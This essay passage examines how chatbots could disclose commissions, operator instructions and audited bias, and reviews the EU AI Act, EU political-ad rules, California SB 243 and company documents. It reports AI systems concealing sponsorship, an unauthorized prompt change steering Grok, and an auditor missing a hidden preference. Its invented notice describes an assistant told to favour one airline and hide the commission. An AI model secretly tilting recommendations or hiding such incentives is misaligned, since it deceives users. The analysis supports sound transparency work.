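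None of the experiments on notices tested whether an auditor's confirmation makes a difference, so the case for including that confirmation rests on argument. Goldman included third-party appraisals among the evidence a novice could use, and an auditor can compare many conversations, not just the one a user sees.

A travel assistant could put most of this into a few lines:

> We earn an 8% commission on Blue Air tickets and nothing on other airlines' tickets. We tell this assistant to suggest Blue Air first and not to tell you about the commission. An auditor we paid, who had full access, tested the assistant in November and found that this changes about 40% of its recommendations. The assistant can see your past bookings unless you turn that off.

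The airline and figures are invented. An account of the chatbot's training would need a separate page. Few companies would choose to publish such a notice, and none of the laws described below requires one.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule for chatbots. Its *Article 50* requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice should help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. But it only has to convey that the chatbot isn't human, which nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew without a notice.

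For AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks such as booking a room or negotiating a contract, the guidelines add a requirement to disclose whom the agent is acting for. A hotel that receives a message from a traveller's agent would therefore learn who had sent it. A shop's assistant that takes orders might have to disclose that it acts for the shop, but not that the shop earns more on one brand.

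The European Union has much more demanding rules for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025 according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, requires each political advertisement to identify its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, so that an industry can't hide behind a pressure group it controls. A notice must also give the sums involved and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU.

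The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) takes a narrower approach. It covers chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user, and exempts those that businesses use only for customer service. The operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must by default remind users it knows are minors of this at least every three hours.

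| What a user would need to know | AI Act, Article 50 | Regulation 2024/900, political advertising only | SB 243, companion chatbots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains, and how | For agents, whom they act for | Sponsor, its controller and the sums paid | No |
| Outcome sought | No | That the message is political, and any election or law it concerns | No |
| Operator's instructions | No | Only the logic of the targeting | No |
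| What training rewarded | No | No | No |
| Size of the tilt | No | No | No |
| What the system knows about the user | That it reads emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Categories of personal data used for targeting | No |
| Who checked | No | No, but outsiders can request records | No |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend the political advertising rules as a model for chatbots, which those rules don't cover. The rules' enforcement provisions would be useful. Sponsors must make truthful declarations. Publishers must keep the notices for seven years and withdraw an advertisement if they can't correct a faulty notice. Journalists and approved researchers can request the underlying records, normally free of charge, and should get an answer within a month.

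For an advertisement, it may be enough to disclose who paid for it and whom it targeted, because the text is fixed and anyone can inspect it. A chatbot writes something different for each user, so regulators who borrowed advertising disclosure rules would also have to require a measurement of how far the sponsor shifts the answers.

Other laws already forbid some of the concealment. The European Commission notes that EU consumer law bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics, and that online platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendation systems. According to Wu and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that it depends on payment. A travel site that hid its commissions might therefore break both EU and US law, though it could probably comply by including a vague sentence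 about partners.

California considered going beyond disclosure. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. This would have restricted how companies acted on their incentive to prolong conversations, whether or not users knew about that incentive. The final law contains neither provision.

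### What companies publish

Advertising labels tell users that somebody has paid for a particular message. OpenAI also says that advertisements in ChatGPT don't influence its answers. An auditor could test this claim by comparing answers to the same questions on plans with and without advertisements, if both plans use the same model.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit instead of revenue, and to not using system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. These promises about the company's aim and the operator's instructions are valuable, but they cover OpenAI's own product, not an assistant that a shop builds on an OpenAI model. The 2025 Model Spec also lists one of the company's interests, protecting itself from legal and reputational harm.

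*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) explains how Claude should behave and why. Because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, it is better evidence of what training rewarded than anything the law requires companies to publish. But it can't show what the model learned. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.1 seldom mentioned the sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' tests, though both models predate the current versions of these documents.

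Some companies also publish their chatbots' system prompts. Anthropic does so for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made the chatbot bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Anyone can check these prompts for instructions that favour a particular party. These disclosures don't cover the prompts that other businesses write for their own chatbots, so a traveller on a booking site learns nothing from them about that site's commissions.

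### When disclosures are wrong or ignored

An honest developer might report that a chatbot has no hidden preferences because an auditor missed one. In Talaei and colleagues' tests, the automated auditor at first usually missed a preference for Fanta. It would be safer for a disclosure to list the subjects and kinds of bias that were tested, so that readers don't assume untested biases are absent.

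Users can't reliably learn a chatbot's incentives by asking it, because the answer comes from the system whose honesty is in question. Even a model that hasn't been told to conceal anything may be unable to describe how training affected it. The European Commission wants chatbots to disclose that they are AI when people ask. This is reasonable because the correct answer is always the same and easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a sponsor influenced the chatbot's last recommendation.

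For this reason, the notice should appear outside the conversation, in words the company is legally responsible for. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the survey page displayed the notice, and the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen. A commercial chatbot that could read its own notice might adjust its arguments to it, much as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment raised their suggestions when estimators knew about the advisers' bonus.

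Companies can also lie, and users may not be able to tell. In Wei and colleagues' study, participants had two conversations with the chatbot after the disclosure. In one of them, they believed the chatbot had received data when it had not. Their ratings of its persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the two conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit.

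Even an accurate notice may have less effect once people have seen it many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect this could happen to the notice in their study, which each participant saw in a single session. The European Commission calls the problem "banner blindness" and thinks one prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough. It expects reminders where the risks are greater, such as with financial or health advice and companion chatbots.

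It makes sense to disclose only once that a chatbot is an AI, because that never changes, but incentives can change from one question to the next. A travel company may earn a commission on flights to Rome and none on flights to Oslo, and a customer who read about commissions when she signed up is unlikely to remember which flights earn one. The company could show a notice only beside recommendations that earn it more than the alternatives would. Regular customers would then see the notice less often than if it appeared beside every recommendation, and it would give them information about the flight they were considering.
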